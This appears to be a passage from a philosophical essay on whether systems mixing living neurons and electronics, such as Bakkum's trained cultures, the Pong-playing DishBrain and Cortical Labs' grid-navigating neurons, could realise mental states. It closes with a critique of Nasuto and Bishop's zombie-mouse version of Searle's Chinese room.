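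The tissue's role in the robot was simple enough that an equation running on a computer could take it over, at least approximately. For a functionalist, this is a good small example of multiple realisability.

The cells could change, however. Karniel and colleagues cut the sensitivity of the robot's left light sensor to a tenth and exposed the system to random lights for about 20 minutes. The robot kept veering to the right after they restored the sensor, so the cause had to be in the tissue. Judging by the model, the output neurons on the right had probably become less excitable. This fits Potter's definition of learning, although the robot had not become better at anything.

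### Training a culture to move in a chosen direction

The clearest case of improvement comes from Bakkum, Chao and Potter (2008), in *Spatio-temporal electrical stimuli shape behavior of an embodied cortical network*. They gave rat cultures a simulated body and trained them to move it in a direction the experimenters chose. *Dynamics of Embodied Dissociated Cortical Cultures* (Bakkum, 2007), the dissertation on which the paper is based, explains the method in detail.

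Every six seconds, the computer sent a pulse to one fixed "probe" electrode and recorded the next 100 milliseconds of activity at the others. It then calculated the centre of that activity:

CA = Σ NₑWₑ / Σ Nₑ

Nₑ is the number of spikes at electrode e, and Wₑ is that electrode's position on the array. The formula works like a centre of mass, so more firing on the left of the dish moves the centre left. A further calculation turned the centre's position into a step by the simulated body. The experimenters set this calculation using the half hour before each training period, to remove any bias due to where the neurons lay.

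If the step fell within 30 degrees of the chosen direction, the culture received background pulses in shuffled order. If not, it received a training pattern of six pulses, 10 milliseconds apart, which the computer repeated until shortly before the next probe. Nobody knew how the cells were connected, so nobody could say in advance which pattern would help. The computer therefore started with 100 random patterns, each with a 1% chance of selection, and adjusted the chances by trial and error. When pattern k improved the next step, its probability changed as follows:

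Pₖ → 1.5Pₖ / (1 + 0.5Pₖ)

When the pattern made the step worse, the rule was:

Pₖ → 0.5Pₖ / (1 − 0.5Pₖ)

The other 99 probabilities shifted so that the total stayed at 100%. One success raised a pattern's probability from 1% to about 1.5%, and one failure lowered it to about 0.5%. The program kept every probability between 0.2% and 50% so that later results could still change which patterns it favoured.

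Bakkum ran six experiments on five cultures. Each experiment had four two-hour training periods with different target directions. A technical fault eliminated one period, leaving 23. By the last ten minutes of a period, the proportion of correct steps had risen on average to 2.88 times its starting level. In 18 of the 23 periods, it ended above the one-in-six level expected from random movement.

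As a control, the computer replayed the same sequence of pulses to the same culture about a day later, but the pulses no longer depended on what the culture did. The proportion of correct steps rose only to 1.24 times its starting level, and the culture moved in the target direction in just 4 of the 23 periods. This makes it unlikely that the pulses had altered the electrodes, or that the sequence would have worked whatever the cells were doing.

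The result is still modest. One in six is a low threshold, five periods failed to exceed it, and the success rate never came close to 100%. Other attempts to train cultures have had similarly inconsistent results. In *The Effect of Slow Electrical Stimuli to Achieve Learning in Cultured Networks*, le Feber, Stegenga and Rutten (2010) repeated an earlier training method that had proved hard to reproduce. The method improved the cultures' responses on average but seemed not to work in some experiments.

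Both the cells and the computer's list of 100 probabilities changed during Bakkum's training. The program that kept the list was itself a simple learner, but some of what the system learned was in the cells. When training stopped and the culture received only background pulses, the simulated body kept moving in the learned direction, and the change in the culture's activity remained detectable for about 80 minutes.

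The distinction between core and total realisers is useful in this real case. After training, the core realiser of the tendency to move north-east, for example, was probably the altered network of cells. The total realiser also included the probe pulse and the calculation that turned firing into steps, since firing in a dish has no compass direction by itself. During training, the system also tended to correct its course when it strayed. That tendency depended on both the program's choice of pulses and the cells' response to them, so its core realiser was arguably partly living and partly electronic.

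It was not a desire to go north-east, though, because a desire would have to help select actions and interact with beliefs about how to get there. The nearest thing to a goal in the system was the target angle, a number the experimenters had typed into the program. If they changed the number, the system began to correct itself towards a different direction, and this required no change of desire in the culture.

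### What the cells lose in the dish

A cortex has layers, regions and long-distance connections, and what any part of it does depends heavily on where its inputs come from and where its outputs go. Separating the cells destroys this organisation. The cells reconnect in the dish, but without the sense organs, muscles and other brain regions that would normally shape their connections. Bakkum estimated that about 1% of synapses in cortical tissue relay signals forward from the senses towards movement, and that the rest carry feedback from many parts of the brain. An engineer can replace the relay by attaching sensors and wheels to the culture, but the other brain regions are still missing.

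Cultured neurons fire in barrages that last about a tenth of a second and recur every few seconds. Potter and colleagues suspected that these barrages were a disorder resembling epilepsy, caused by the lack of sensory input, and that they might erase whatever the experimenters tried to teach the cells. Steady background stimulation reduces the barrages. According to *Dissociated neuronal cultures as model systems for self-organized prediction*, Chao and colleagues found that it also protected learned changes in both simulated and living networks.

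Potter and colleagues could fairly reply that a culture keeps much of the complexity of real brain circuits, because it contains real neurons that change in subtle ways. Bakkum found, for example, that patterned stimulation changed how fast impulses travelled along nerve fibres, and that the change persisted when drugs blocked the synapses. A chip that copied only the strengths of the connections would not reproduce this change.

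But having realistic cells does not ensure that a system has states that play the roles psychology describes. In Lewis's method, a state counts as pain only if other states in the same system play the roles of anxiety, the belief that something is wrong, the desire for relief and so on. A culture of neurons has no obvious candidates for any of these. Attaching a robot adds inputs and outputs, but the culture still lacks states to play nearly all the roles between them.

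A "punishing" train of pulses that follows collisions and makes them rarer has a little of the role of pain. In Bakkum's experiments, however, the pulses for a step outside the target range, which the experimenters described as wrong, came through the same set of electrodes as the pulses for a right step, and at similar rates. The two kinds differed mainly in whether the order of the pulses repeated. There is no sign that the culture itself ranked one kind below the other, as Putnam's account of pain would require.

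None of this counts against mixed realisers in general. The obstacle is the missing organisation, not the join between cells and circuits, and researchers can restore some organisation or avoid destroying it, as with the lamprey's brainstem. In *Modular Neuronal Assemblies Embodied in a Closed-Loop Environment*, Tessadori, Bisio and colleagues (2012) took a step towards restoring it by using modular networks of cells from the hippocampus, a brain region important for memory, to steer a virtual robot around obstacles. But a few modules are still far from the organisation of a rat's brain, let alone a human one.

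Better organisation might not settle whether a culture's activity is about anything. Manson (2004), in *Brains, vats and neurally-controlled animats*, compares these cultures to the philosopher's brain in a vat, which receives all its experience from a computer. Semantic externalists hold that what a thought means depends partly on the thinker's community and surroundings. If they are right, it is hard to say what a culture's firing could mean when its only surroundings are a simulation. In that case, experimenters who hope to learn how brains represent the world may be studying the wrong thing. Manson's preferred answer draws on the animat's origins in artificial life research, where an explanation of behaviour need not assume inner representations. On that view, a culture can help steer a robot away from a wall without any of its activity representing the wall.

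## Human neurons on a chip playing Pong and finding a target

In Bakkum's experiments, the culture and the program that trained it both changed, so it was hard to tell how much of the learning took place in the cells. Two later experiments kept the software essentially fixed during the task. Kagan, Kitchen and colleagues (2022), in *In vitro neurons learn and exhibit sentience*, had cultures of mouse and human neurons play a simplified version of Pong. Zhou, Tanneberg and colleagues (2026), in *Embodied Neurocomputation*, had human neurons look for food in a simulated grid. Both teams included researchers from Cortical Labs, an Australian company that sells access to living neurons, and Honda's European research institute took part in the grid experiment.

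### Pong with one paddle

Some of the Pong cultures came from the cortex of mouse embryos, with about 800,000 cells on each chip. Others were human neurons that the team grew from stem cells, with up to about a million on each chip. The electrode array could record from 1,024 points at once, but only eight electrodes carried signals about the game.

The culture controlled a paddle on one side of a simulated court, and the ball bounced off the other walls. The ball's position relative to the paddle determined which of the eight electrodes pulsed, and its distance determined the pulse rate, which rose from 4 pulses a second at the far wall to 40 a second at the paddle. Every 10 milliseconds, the software compared the number of spikes in two "motor regions" of the chip and moved the paddle up or down according to which was more active. Few cultures are equally active everywhere, so the software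 scaled each region's activity towards a common level.

When the paddle hit the ball, all eight electrodes delivered the same regular burst of 100 pulses a second for a tenth of a second. When the paddle missed, the culture received four seconds of stronger pulses at random electrodes and times. After a pause, a new ball set off in a random direction.

This choice of feedback came from the free energy principle, a theory associated with Karl Friston, who co-wrote the paper. According to the theory, any system that maintains itself tends to make its inputs less surprising, either by improving its predictions or by acting to make them come true. If this applies to a dish of neurons, an experimenter can train it without anything like pleasure or pain. The cells should come to avoid misses because misses bring unpredictable pulses.

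Kagan and colleagues compared the first five minutes of each session with the remaining fifteen. The average number of hits in a rally rose significantly in both the mouse cultures (t = 6.15) and the human ones (t = 10.44). Here t is the average improvement divided by its statistical uncertainty. If each session's two periods count as a pair, these values correspond to improvements of very roughly 0.6 and 0.9 standard deviations. None of the main controls improved. These were chips that held fluid but no cells, cultures that moved the paddle but received no signals about the ball, and a simulated player that moved at random. The random player moved its paddle more than the neurons did without improving, so more movement alone does not explain the neurons' improvement.

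The 138 human sessions came from only 11 cultures, and repeated sessions with one culture are not independent, so the p-values (below 10⁻¹⁸ for the human cells) probably overstate the strength of the evidence. The human cultures also started out worse than the chips without cells, so part of their improvement was recovery from a bad start. They still finished with longer rallies than any control.

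During the pilot studies, control chips without cells had appeared to play better than they should have. The team suspected that the software was counting its own electrical pulses as spikes, so that a signal about the ball could move the paddle with no neurons involved. They changed the software to ignore the motor regions whenever it sent a pulse.

### What the feedback does

A further experiment varied the feedback over 486 sessions. Some cultures received the usual pulses after hits and misses. Others received silence after a miss, followed by a new ball in a random direction. In a "no feedback" condition, the ball bounced off the wall behind the paddle and play went on. Only the cultures with the usual pulses improved significantly during a session. The cultures that received silence did less well, but still better than those with no feedback, which had the same information about the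 ball. Signals about the ball were therefore not enough on their own, and what happened next also had to depend on whether the paddle hit it.

Kagan and colleagues suggest that silence had some effect because the new ball's direction was unpredictable. They also measured the information entropy of the cells' own activity, which is higher when the activity is harder to predict. Entropy was lower during play than at rest, and it rose after random pulses, as they had expected. But it rose even more after silence, from which the cultures learned less. If cells learned to avoid whatever made their own activity less predictable, silence should have worked at least as well as random pulses. Kagan and colleagues accept that their evidence for the theory is not conclusive.

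They also mention a more mundane explanation. Regular, rapid pulses may strengthen the connections that were active just before a hit, while random pulses disrupt the ones that led to a miss. On this account, the connections that produce hits tend to survive without the culture having any preference for predictable input. This seems to me at least as plausible as the free energy explanation, and the Pong results do not clearly favour either.

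Kagan and colleagues also found no robust improvement from one day to the next, and the cultures seemed to start learning over in each new session.

### The argument over "sentience"

The paper's title caused a dispute. Kagan and colleagues had defined sentience as being "responsive to sensory impressions" through adaptive internal processes. Thirty researchers objected in a letter to *Neuron*, *A response to claims of emergent intelligence and sentience in a dish* (Balci, Ben Hamed and colleagues, 2023). According to Fierce Biotech's *Neuron, meet silicon*, they wrote that no robust consensus supported this use of "intelligence" and "sentience", and that the results were too weak to support such strong conclusions. They also worried that overselling would damage science's credibility and start ethical debates based on a misunderstanding.

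In *Scientific communication and the semantics of sentience* (2023), Kagan, Razi and colleagues replied that they had meant "sentience" to be a deflationary technical term, like "surprise" and "belief" in work on the free energy principle. There, "surprise" is a measure of how improbable an input is, and a "belief" is a probability distribution. They denied seeking publicity, and pointed out that researchers have already proposed at least 71 definitions of intelligence. But they agreed that the field needs shared definitions, proposed that papers include glossaries, and conceded that their introduction had left out earlier work that Balci and colleagues had identified.

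Scientists may define a term as they like, and this definition of "sentience" doesn't refer to feeling. But the title appears without the definition, and many readers take the word to mean the capacity for experience, as Rouleau and Levin do. Anil Seth avoids the word in *Conscious artificial intelligence and biological naturalism* because some authors use it for mere responsiveness and others for experiences that feel good or bad.

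The definition is also very easy to satisfy. Zhou and colleagues compared their neurons with a small learning program that had eight units in its hidden layer. The program responds to a sensor and adjusts itself according to the results, so it counts as sentient too, unless "sensory" or "internal" is implicitly restricted to living things. The definition leaves out material, which a functionalist might welcome, but it also leaves out nearly everything in the role of an experience, such as its connections with beliefs, desires and memory. It therefore gives no reason to attribute an experience to either the program or the cells. Tara Spires-Jones was more accurate when she told the Science Media Centre that the dishes showed simple circuit responses that were interesting and scientifically important.

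### Neurons over the internet

Cortical Labs later put a similar arrangement into a commercial device, the CL1. It contains about 800,000 human neurons on an array of 64 electrodes, 60 of which users can control. Customers can remotely send pulses to a culture in Melbourne and receive its spikes. The device draws about 23 watts. Researchers can also rent cells from a competing service, Neuroplatform. National Geographic's *Scientists want to build 'living' computers* describes how a team at the University of Bristol used Neuroplatform's clumps of brain tissue in a system that reads Braille characters with 83% accuracy.

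Figures like this do not show how much the living part has learned. Schottlender, Volkova and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Encoding Strategies for Closed-Loop Classification in Biological Neural Networks*, used a CL1 to tell a handwritten 0 from a 1. They shrank each image to 16 pixels, turned the pixels into pulses at 16 electrodes, and trained a program to classify the culture's responses. In the best configuration, accuracy was already 91.9% before the culture received any feedback. At that stage the cells only had to respond differently to different pulses, because the program had learned which response went with which digit. With feedback, accuracy rose to 95.6%, and only that rise of 3.7 percentage points might reflect learning in the cells. This was the best result from 55 sessions with that type of encoding, all on one culture, and with the other types accuracy fell once feedback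 began. With four kinds of image instead of two, accuracy was 50.6%, compared with 25% for guessing.

Cortical Labs has also presented a robot dog that works with living neurons, and HIVE, a system of 15 units. So far, the claims about both are based on company statements. A robot dog can walk and keep its balance with ordinary software, so even a very good demonstration would not show what the neurons added. That requires experiments in which the artificial parts cannot learn, and the grid study is the most thorough attempt at such an experiment.

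### One step towards the food

Zhou and colleagues simulated an agent on a walled grid of 6 by 6 squares. At each step, the agent could move forward, turn left or turn right. The grid contained a piece of "food" with an "odour" that weakened with distance. When the agent reached the food, it scored and the food moved elsewhere.

They describe the path from the sensor to the action as three functions, one after another:

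yₜ = d(b(e(xₜ)))

Here xₜ is the sensor reading at step t, and yₜ is the action. The encoder e turns the reading into electrical pulses, the culture b turns the pulses into spikes, and the decoder d turns the spikes into the action. Of the three, only b is supposed to change during a trial.

The reading x is −1 if the odour is strongest to the agent's left, 0 if it is strongest straight ahead, and +1 if it is strongest to the right or behind. The encoder converts this into a pulse frequency:

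F(x) = F_min + (F_max − F_min) × (x − x_min) / (x_max − x_min)

In one successful setting, F_min was 4 pulses a second and F_max was 40. Since x runs from −1 to +1, food on the left gives 4 pulses a second, food ahead gives 22, and food on the right or behind gives 40.

Suppose the food is straight ahead. For two seconds, all the electrodes in an area at the centre of the chip pulse together 22 times a second. During this time, the software counts spikes in three other areas, all equally far from the centre, and compares each count with that area's activity before the episode began. If the "forward" area shows the largest relative activity, the agent moves forward one square. This brings it closer to the food, where the odour is stronger, so the reward is positive and the culture receives five regular bursts of pulses. If the "left" area had been the most active, the agent would have turned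 away and the culture would have received pulses at random electrodes and irregular intervals. Either kind of feedback lasts four seconds, and then the software takes a new reading.

Every electrode in the central area receives the same pulses, so the location of the pulses contains no information about the food. To succeed, the culture has to turn a difference in pulse frequency at the centre into a difference in where the surrounding cells fire.

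The agent earns 2 points for reaching the food and loses 0.2 for hitting a wall. For any other action, its reward is the change in odour. If the odour depends only on distance, as its formula suggests, an agent that turns towards the food earns nothing, because it has not come any closer. A reward of zero triggers the random pulses, so the culture would receive the same feedback for a correct turn as for a wrong one, and could learn directly only when to move forward. This fits Zhou and colleagues' finding that the improvement came mainly from better use of the forward action.

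### Searching for settings that work

Nobody knew which pulses would suit the task, so Zhou and colleagues varied six features of the encoding: the lowest and highest frequency, the current, the width of each pulse, and two timing settings. Four values for each frequency and three for each of the other features gave 1,296 combinations. They tested the combinations on 26 cultures over about 4,000 hours.

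In the first stage, cultures had 30 steps with each combination. Sixty-four combinations went on to longer trials, either 150 steps without a break or five episodes of 30 steps with two-minute rests between them. Twelve combinations consistently did better than the controls. All twelve used the strongest current available and a lowest frequency of 4 pulses a second, and none went above 80 pulses a second.

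Zhou and colleagues compared the cultures with a deep Q-network, a program that learns to estimate how much reward each action will bring. With the same number of interactions, the best cultures scored 1.18 times as much as the program in the unbroken trials and 1.25 times as much in the trials with rests. The researchers had tuned the program by trying about 9,500 versions of its settings, but it still needed at least 20 episodes to match what the cultures achieved after five.

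The comparison is still narrow. The program improved with practice, reaching about three quarters of the maximum score with up to 1,000 episodes. An ordinary program with one fixed rule, to turn towards the odour and otherwise go forward, would need no practice. Zhou and colleagues left out such rules because they wanted to compare learners. They found that a culture can learn more from its first 150 steps than this kind of program can, but this is not evidence that neurons are better at navigation.

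### Whether the cells did the learning

The learning is attributed to the cells mainly because nothing else was supposed to change. The formula for the pulses, the assignment of areas to actions and the rules for feedback all stayed the same throughout a trial. If the agent responded better to the same reading in the fifth episode than in the first, the difference should lie in b. The decoder was not completely fixed, because the software measured each area's normal activity afresh before every episode. But that adjustment did not depend on the food, so it could not by itself have steered the agent towards it.

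Zhou and colleagues measured how often the action matched the reading, with left matching −1, forward matching 0 and right matching +1. Random choices would match 33% of the time.

| Match between reading and action (%) | Episode 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best 1% | 39 | 33 | 36 | 39 | 53 |
| Best 1%, with left and right swapped afterwards | 33 | 30 | 33 | 37 | 41 |
| Worst 1% | 21 | 19 | 20 | 18 | 16 |
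| Chips without cells | 7 | 10 | 9 | 9 | 9 |

The chips without cells scored far below chance and hardly changed, so the electronics did not solve the task alone. In the best cultures, almost all of the improvement came in the last episode, and the match was no better in the fourth episode than in the first.

As another control, Zhou and colleagues took the recordings from the best cultures and reassigned the three areas to different actions. If the agent had succeeded only because the pulses made the whole culture more active, this change should not have mattered. But the improvement disappeared on average across the five possible wrong assignments.

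This averaged control adds no evidence beyond the rise in the true assignment's success rate, because the average can be calculated from that rate. At any step, one area is the most active and one action is correct. Exactly two of the six possible ways to assign the actions give the most active area the correct action, so the six success rates must add up to 2. If the true assignment has a success rate of A, the other five must average (2 − A)/5. In the fifth episode A was 0.528, which gives 0.294, matching the published average. When the true assignment improves, the average of the others must fall slightly, whatever the cells are doing.

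Swapping the assignments for left and right while leaving forward alone kept about two thirds of the upward trend. The cultures had therefore learned mostly about when to go forward, and much less about which way to turn.

A more serious worry is that the cultures in the table were selected. Potter's group knew that cultures drift over time without any training. If many drift at random, some will come to respond in ways that suit the task better and others in ways that suit it worse. The best 1% would then tend to improve and the worst 1% to deteriorate, as they do in the table, even if none had learned from the feedback. Zhou and colleagues read the decline in the worst group as adaptation that happened not to serve the task, but drift might explain it too.

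The best evidence that the results were not just lucky drift is that the successful settings also worked in other cultures, which the team tested in different sessions. Drift would give no reason for the same settings to keep working. The grid study had no control like Bakkum's, which replayed the training pulses to a living culture regardless of what it did, and which would have addressed the problem more directly. The Pong study's "no feedback" condition is closer to such a control, but it also changed the pulses themselves.

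Zhou and colleagues acknowledge several other limits. Cultures rested for two minutes between trials, the same as between episodes, so the effects of one setting may have carried over into the next. The encoding and the feedback used the same current and pulse width, making it hard to tell which of them a good setting had improved. A single three-valued sensor on a small grid is much simpler than any animal's senses. The episodes also reused the same sequence of food positions, so some of the improvement could be specific to that sequence.

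On balance, I think it likely that some cultures did learn from the feedback, though less than the figures for the best 1% suggest.

### Parts that adapt to each other

Barros, López Bernal and Scherer (2026), in *Biological-Hybrid Intelligence*, propose a stricter standard for hybrids. Activity in the living part must change something that the artificial part uses to learn. The artificial part must influence the living part, by stimulating it or through the effects of its actions. Both parts must also adapt measurably because of their interaction. By "intelligence" they mean improving at a task, and they set aside consciousness and sentience.

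Neither the Pong system nor the grid system qualifies, because the software in the loop did not learn. In the grid study, a program used the cultures' scores to search for good settings, but it ran between trials and did not help steer the agent. The digit classifier does not qualify either, because Schottlender and colleagues stopped training it before the feedback began. The older system of Bakkum, Chao and Potter seems to meet all three conditions. In that system, the culture and the program's list of probabilities each changed in response to the other.

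Freezing the artificial parts makes it much easier to show that the cells learned, but it also prevents the system from being a hybrid in this demanding sense. If both parts adapt, the system may learn more, but it is harder to tell which part is responsible.

The standard is sensible for engineers who want to divide a task between cells and software, but a mixed realiser need not meet it. In the half-living counting machine, the count depended on both the neurons and the circuit, although neither ever learned anything. Two parts could also adapt to each other for months without jointly realising a belief or a desire.

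Barros and colleagues' "codependent" mode is more relevant to minds. In this mode neither part can do the task without the changing state of the other. They imagine an AI system that looks for the best sequence of drugs by testing them on a small living model of a patient's disease. Each drug changes how the tissue responds to the next one, so stored measurements from an earlier experiment could not replace the tissue. This is also why a recording fails Block's requirement about how a system would have responded to different inputs. If a memory or a plan in such a system depended on the tissue and the program in this way, the core realiser of that state, and not just its total realiser, might be mixed.

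### What "navigating towards food" describes

The grid system is simpler than that, but it is natural to say that it navigates towards food. It is not obvious what this description is true of. On a sceptical view, it is true only of the picture on the screen. The NESS (2022), a science blog, made this point about Pong, calling the game "essentially just a metaphor" for pulses and responses that a computer could have displayed in hundreds of other ways.

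This is right about the food, which the neurons never eat. Their nutrients come from the fluid in the dish, which a person or a pump replaces regardless of the score. "Food" is the observer's label, and if a programmer relabelled the food as a burning house and the agent as a fire engine, every pulse would stay the same.

The word "towards" is different, because the program calculates where the agent and its target are, and the pulses depend on the result. In the good runs, the culture's responses bring the agent to its target more often than replayed spontaneous activity does. The target also moves each time the agent reaches it, so the agent has to approach it in more than one place. An observer could describe this in other words, but it would be false to say that the agent tended to avoid its target.

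However, the whole loop approaches the target, not the cells. The cells contribute a tendency to fire more in one area when the central pulses come at one frequency, and more in another area when the frequency changes. As with the Reading robot, the experimenters decided which movement that firing would produce. The altered culture is therefore probably the core realiser of the learned behaviour, as in Bakkum's experiments, while the total realiser also includes the encoder and decoder.

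A functionalist could therefore accept that this system has a state with a mixed total realiser, and that the state is related to approaching a target. Calling the state a desire for the target is a much stronger claim. A rat that wants food will usually find another way to it when its usual route is blocked, but the cultures have not been shown to do anything comparable. If they have a goal, it may be to receive regular pulses instead of random ones, and approaching the target may just happen to achieve that. If the regular pulses merely strengthen recently active connections, the cultures do not have that goal either.

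An experiment could help to decide between these possibilities by swapping left and right during a live trial, once a culture had learned to turn correctly in both directions. Zhou and colleagues made the swap only in recordings, when the cells could no longer respond to it. A culture with only a fixed habit would keep turning the wrong way until feedback slowly replaced that habit. If a culture recovered faster after each further swap, it would have learned something more general than which area should fire, and there would be a better case for saying that the cells themselves had a goal.

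## A mouse driven by a program, and the Chinese room

Suppose an engineer trained a dish of neurons to answer written questions in Chinese instead of finding a target on a grid. Each character would reach the neurons as a pattern of pulses, and software would turn their firing into a written reply. John Searle argued in 1980 that a computer doing this job would not understand Chinese, however good its answers. *Of (zombie) mice and animats* (Nasuto and Bishop, 2013) concluded that using living neurons makes no difference. Slawomir Nasuto had helped to build the Reading robot, so he had no obvious reason to play down what such machines could do.

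### Searle in the room

Searle was responding to a program by Roger Schank's group at Yale that answered questions about short stories. In one story, a man orders a hamburger, finds it burned to a crisp and storms out without paying. Because the program stored information about what usually happens in restaurants, it could work out that the man did not eat the hamburger, although the story does not include that detail. Some researchers held that such a program literally understood the story.

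In *Minds, brains, and programs*, Searle (1980) imagines himself locked in a room with batches of Chinese writing and a set of rules in English. The rules tell him which characters to send out in response to those he receives, and he identifies the characters only by their shapes. Unknown to him, the people outside are sending in stories and questions, and they treat what he sends out as answers. The answers are as good as a native speaker's, yet Searle understands no Chinese. He does everything a computer does when it runs the program, so a computer cannot understand Chinese just by running it.

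The story assumes that a program could answer as well as a native speaker. In 2001 Robert Damper dismissed the argument because he thought such a program was science fiction, an objection that language models have since made obsolete. Searle thinks the program lacks intentionality, the property of being about something. For a Chinese speaker, the word for a hamburger is about hamburgers, but for Searle it is a squiggle that he matches to another squiggle.

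According to the "systems reply", Searle is only one part of a system that also includes the rules and his notes, and the whole system understands Chinese. Searle answers that if he memorised the rules and did all the work in his head, he would contain the entire system and still not understand Chinese.

The "robot reply" puts the computer inside a robot with a camera and arms, so that its symbols have some connection with real hamburgers. Searle answered that this would only give him more symbols. Some of the symbols he received might come from the camera, and some he sent out might move an arm, but he would not know this. Jerry Fodor objected that a man passing symbols around inside a robot's head may be the wrong kind of link between symbols and the world, which would not show that every kind fails. He admitted that nobody knew what the right kind was.

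Searle also considered a program that simulates every neuron in a Chinese speaker's brain. He thought it would not understand Chinese either, because it would copy the pattern of firing without the brain's power to cause mental states. Water pipes and valves could produce the same pattern. But he thought that a man-made machine with real neurons, sufficiently like ours, obviously could think. An animat's neurons are real rather than simulated, so Searle's argument does not rule out animats as it rules out computers.

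### Who is in charge

Nasuto and Bishop divide hybrids by "who is in charge", which can be a sentient being or a formal system (one that handles symbols by rules, regardless of what they mean). Cochlear implants, artificial limbs and devices that let people control a computer with their brain activity belong to the first group. These hybrids can't test Searle's argument, because the person could supply all the understanding. If a woman with a cochlear implant understands Chinese, that is no evidence that the implant does. Nasuto and Bishop therefore look for a hybrid in which a formal system is in charge, and they put existing animats in this group.

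It is unclear whether these hybrids belong with the mouse driven by a program. The Reading robot's software followed rules, but its neurons did not, and the robot turned because the neurons responded. In Bakkum's experiments, a program chose the training pulses, but the culture kept its learned tendency for a while after the training stopped. There may also be hybrids that neither the tissue nor the software controls, such as those in which the two adapt to each other.

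Nasuto and Bishop make a serious case for animats before arguing against them. The Reading cultures had working synapses of both main kinds, excitatory and inhibitory, as well as neurons that release acetylcholine and synapses that respond to it. In an intact brain, changes in acetylcholine alter how the whole cortex works, and many neuroscientists link acetylcholine to working memory, learning and attention.

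The cultures' organisation was promising too. Their connections were random at first, but teams at Reading and in Potter's laboratory found that these developed into "small-world" networks, in which most links are local but a signal can get from any point to any other in a few steps. Activity in the cortex has a similar structure. The cultures also settled into temporary patterns of activity like those researchers have linked to perception and working memory in animals. Bakkum's results suggested that training could change what a culture does, and Nasuto and Bishop thought it could in principle teach a culture any association, including the one between Chinese questions and their answers.

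This shows that the cultures contain some of the ingredients of cognition. They have the chemistry of attention, which a conventional robot lacks, although having it is not the same as attending to something.

### The vat that turns into a body

Nasuto and Bishop's first objection is that an animat lacks a proper body, even when it has a robot. They rely on *Embodiment or Envatment?* (2010), in which Cosmelli and Thompson considered the philosopher's brain in a vat and asked what the vat would have to do.

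The vat would have to do a great deal. A human brain is about 2% of the body's mass but uses about 20% of the energy the body gets from oxygen. When neurons in one region become more active, the blood supply to that region increases, so the vat would have to adjust the supply region by region. The brain also helps control its own sugar supply by triggering the release of cortisol and adrenaline, which raise blood glucose, and the cortisol then acts back on the brain. Even a simulated view would require a device that stimulates every fibre of the optic nerve and changes the signal whenever the brain tries to move the eyes.

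In each case, what the brain needs depends on what it is doing at that moment. The vat and the brain would therefore have to regulate each other. Cosmelli and Thompson propose that the combined system must meet two requirements:

1. It must control the flow of matter and energy through itself, so as to maintain the conditions it needs to survive.
2. It must control its own sensing and movement in the outside world.

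A vat that did all this would be a substitute body. Cosmelli and Thompson offer this as a default assumption that further evidence could overturn. From this they conclude that the total realiser of the brain's consciousness would be the brain and the vat together. They also doubt that the core realiser is made only of neurons, because any change in the neurons immediately changes the blood flow and chemistry around them.

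An animat's equipment falls far short of this. It keeps the cells alive and connects them to a robot, but the cells do not regulate the equipment. Nasuto and Bishop therefore regard an animat as closer to a brain in a vat than to an animal. *Zombie mouse in a Chinese room* (Nasuto, Bishop and colleagues, 2015), a later paper, acknowledges that Cosmelli and Thompson were writing about consciousness, but suggests that the argument might also apply to intentionality.

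Someone could accept all the physiology and still deny that the body is part of the realiser, because the body might be only a background condition, like the oxygen that a person's circulation needs. In *Minding the Body*, Hanna quotes an argument of this kind from the philosopher Andy Clark, which holds that if conscious experience depends on very fast processing, and the rest of the body passes on only slower signals, then the body can influence that processing but cannot be part of it. Cosmelli and Thompson reply that nobody yet has a clear way to separate causes of consciousness from parts of its realiser, and that if the crucial brain processes could not occur without a body, there would be reason to count the body as a part. But that does not seem to be enough, since the same reasoning would make oxygen a part of the realiser.

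If Cosmelli and Thompson are right, though, their argument gives some unexpected support to mixed realisers. They allow the vat to have synthetic blood vessels if these respond as real ones do. The consciousness of a living brain in a self-regulating, largely artificial body would then have a mixed total realiser, and perhaps a mixed core realiser too. So their argument counts against the animats that engineers have built, but not against hybrids in general.

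### From a steered rat to a driven mouse

Nasuto and Bishop's second objection is that even a perfect body would not help if a program imposed the behaviour. Starting from real experiments, they illustrate this with an imagined animal that has nothing wrong with its body.

In 2002 John Chapin's group steered rats by remote control. Using electrodes, they stimulated the parts of a rat's brain that process touch from the whiskers to signal which way to turn, and stimulated a pathway involved in pleasure when it turned correctly. After several days of training the rats followed the signals without this reward. The experimenters could guide them through different surroundings and get them to climb, although the rats refused to do things they perceived as dangerous.

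These rats do not suit Nasuto and Bishop's purpose, because the training relied on their desires. A rat that wants a reward and can tell two signals apart might give the signals some meaning of its own. The experiment would then have the same problem as the cochlear implant.

Optogenetics, a method of controlling neurons with light, avoids this. Experimenters use a virus to make chosen neurons produce light-sensitive proteins, which come from algae or bacteria. Depending on the protein, light then makes a neuron fire or keeps it silent. In 2007 Karl Deisseroth's group shone light on the right motor cortex of a freely moving mouse, and the mouse kept turning left. It had no training and got no reward, and it went back to exploring when the light went off.

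Nasuto and Bishop's imagined mouse takes this much further:

1. The mouse has a healthy body, an intact brain and normal senses.
2. Experimenters make many of its neurons sensitive to light, so that they can turn each kind of neuron on or off to the millisecond.
3. A question in Chinese produces a certain pattern of activity in the mouse's brain.
4. A controller observes this activity and, following the program's rules, uses light to take the brain through a series of further patterns.
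5. These patterns make the mouse press levers that spell out a good answer in Chinese.

Nasuto and Bishop call this a "zombie mouse". Philosophers usually use "zombie" for a creature that behaves as if it were conscious but has no experience. This mouse may well have experiences, and presumably feels its paws move, but the movements are not its own doing. Nasuto and colleagues compare it to people with alien hand syndrome, whose hand acts without their intending it. Such people can see what the hand is doing only as another person could.

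Nasuto and Bishop think the mouse clearly would not come to understand the questions. Its body is as good as a body can be, so a better robot body would not make an animat trained to follow the same rules understand them either.

Nasuto and Bishop argue that the mouse fails because cause and effect run in the wrong direction. A hungry mouse normally moves because it needs food, whereas the driven mouse moves because of the light and then has to replace the energy it used. They favour enactivism, which explains cognition through a living thing's active dealings with its surroundings. In their version, actions have meaning for an animal because they serve its needs.

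### Does the mouse run the program?

The description of the mouse does not specify what happens inside its brain. If the light produces every pattern in turn, the mouse's brain is not running the program, because none of the patterns causes the next. If the controller stopped halfway through an answer, the mouse would not finish it. Searle's argument depends on his carrying out every step himself, so that he has everything a computer has. The mouse is more like Searle with wires in his arm that make his hand write Chinese. Everyone already agrees that he would not understand what he wrote.

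A functionalist can agree, on functionalist grounds, that this mouse does not understand, because the patterns in its brain do not cause one another, any more than the moments of a recording do. The case is therefore no evidence against functionalism.

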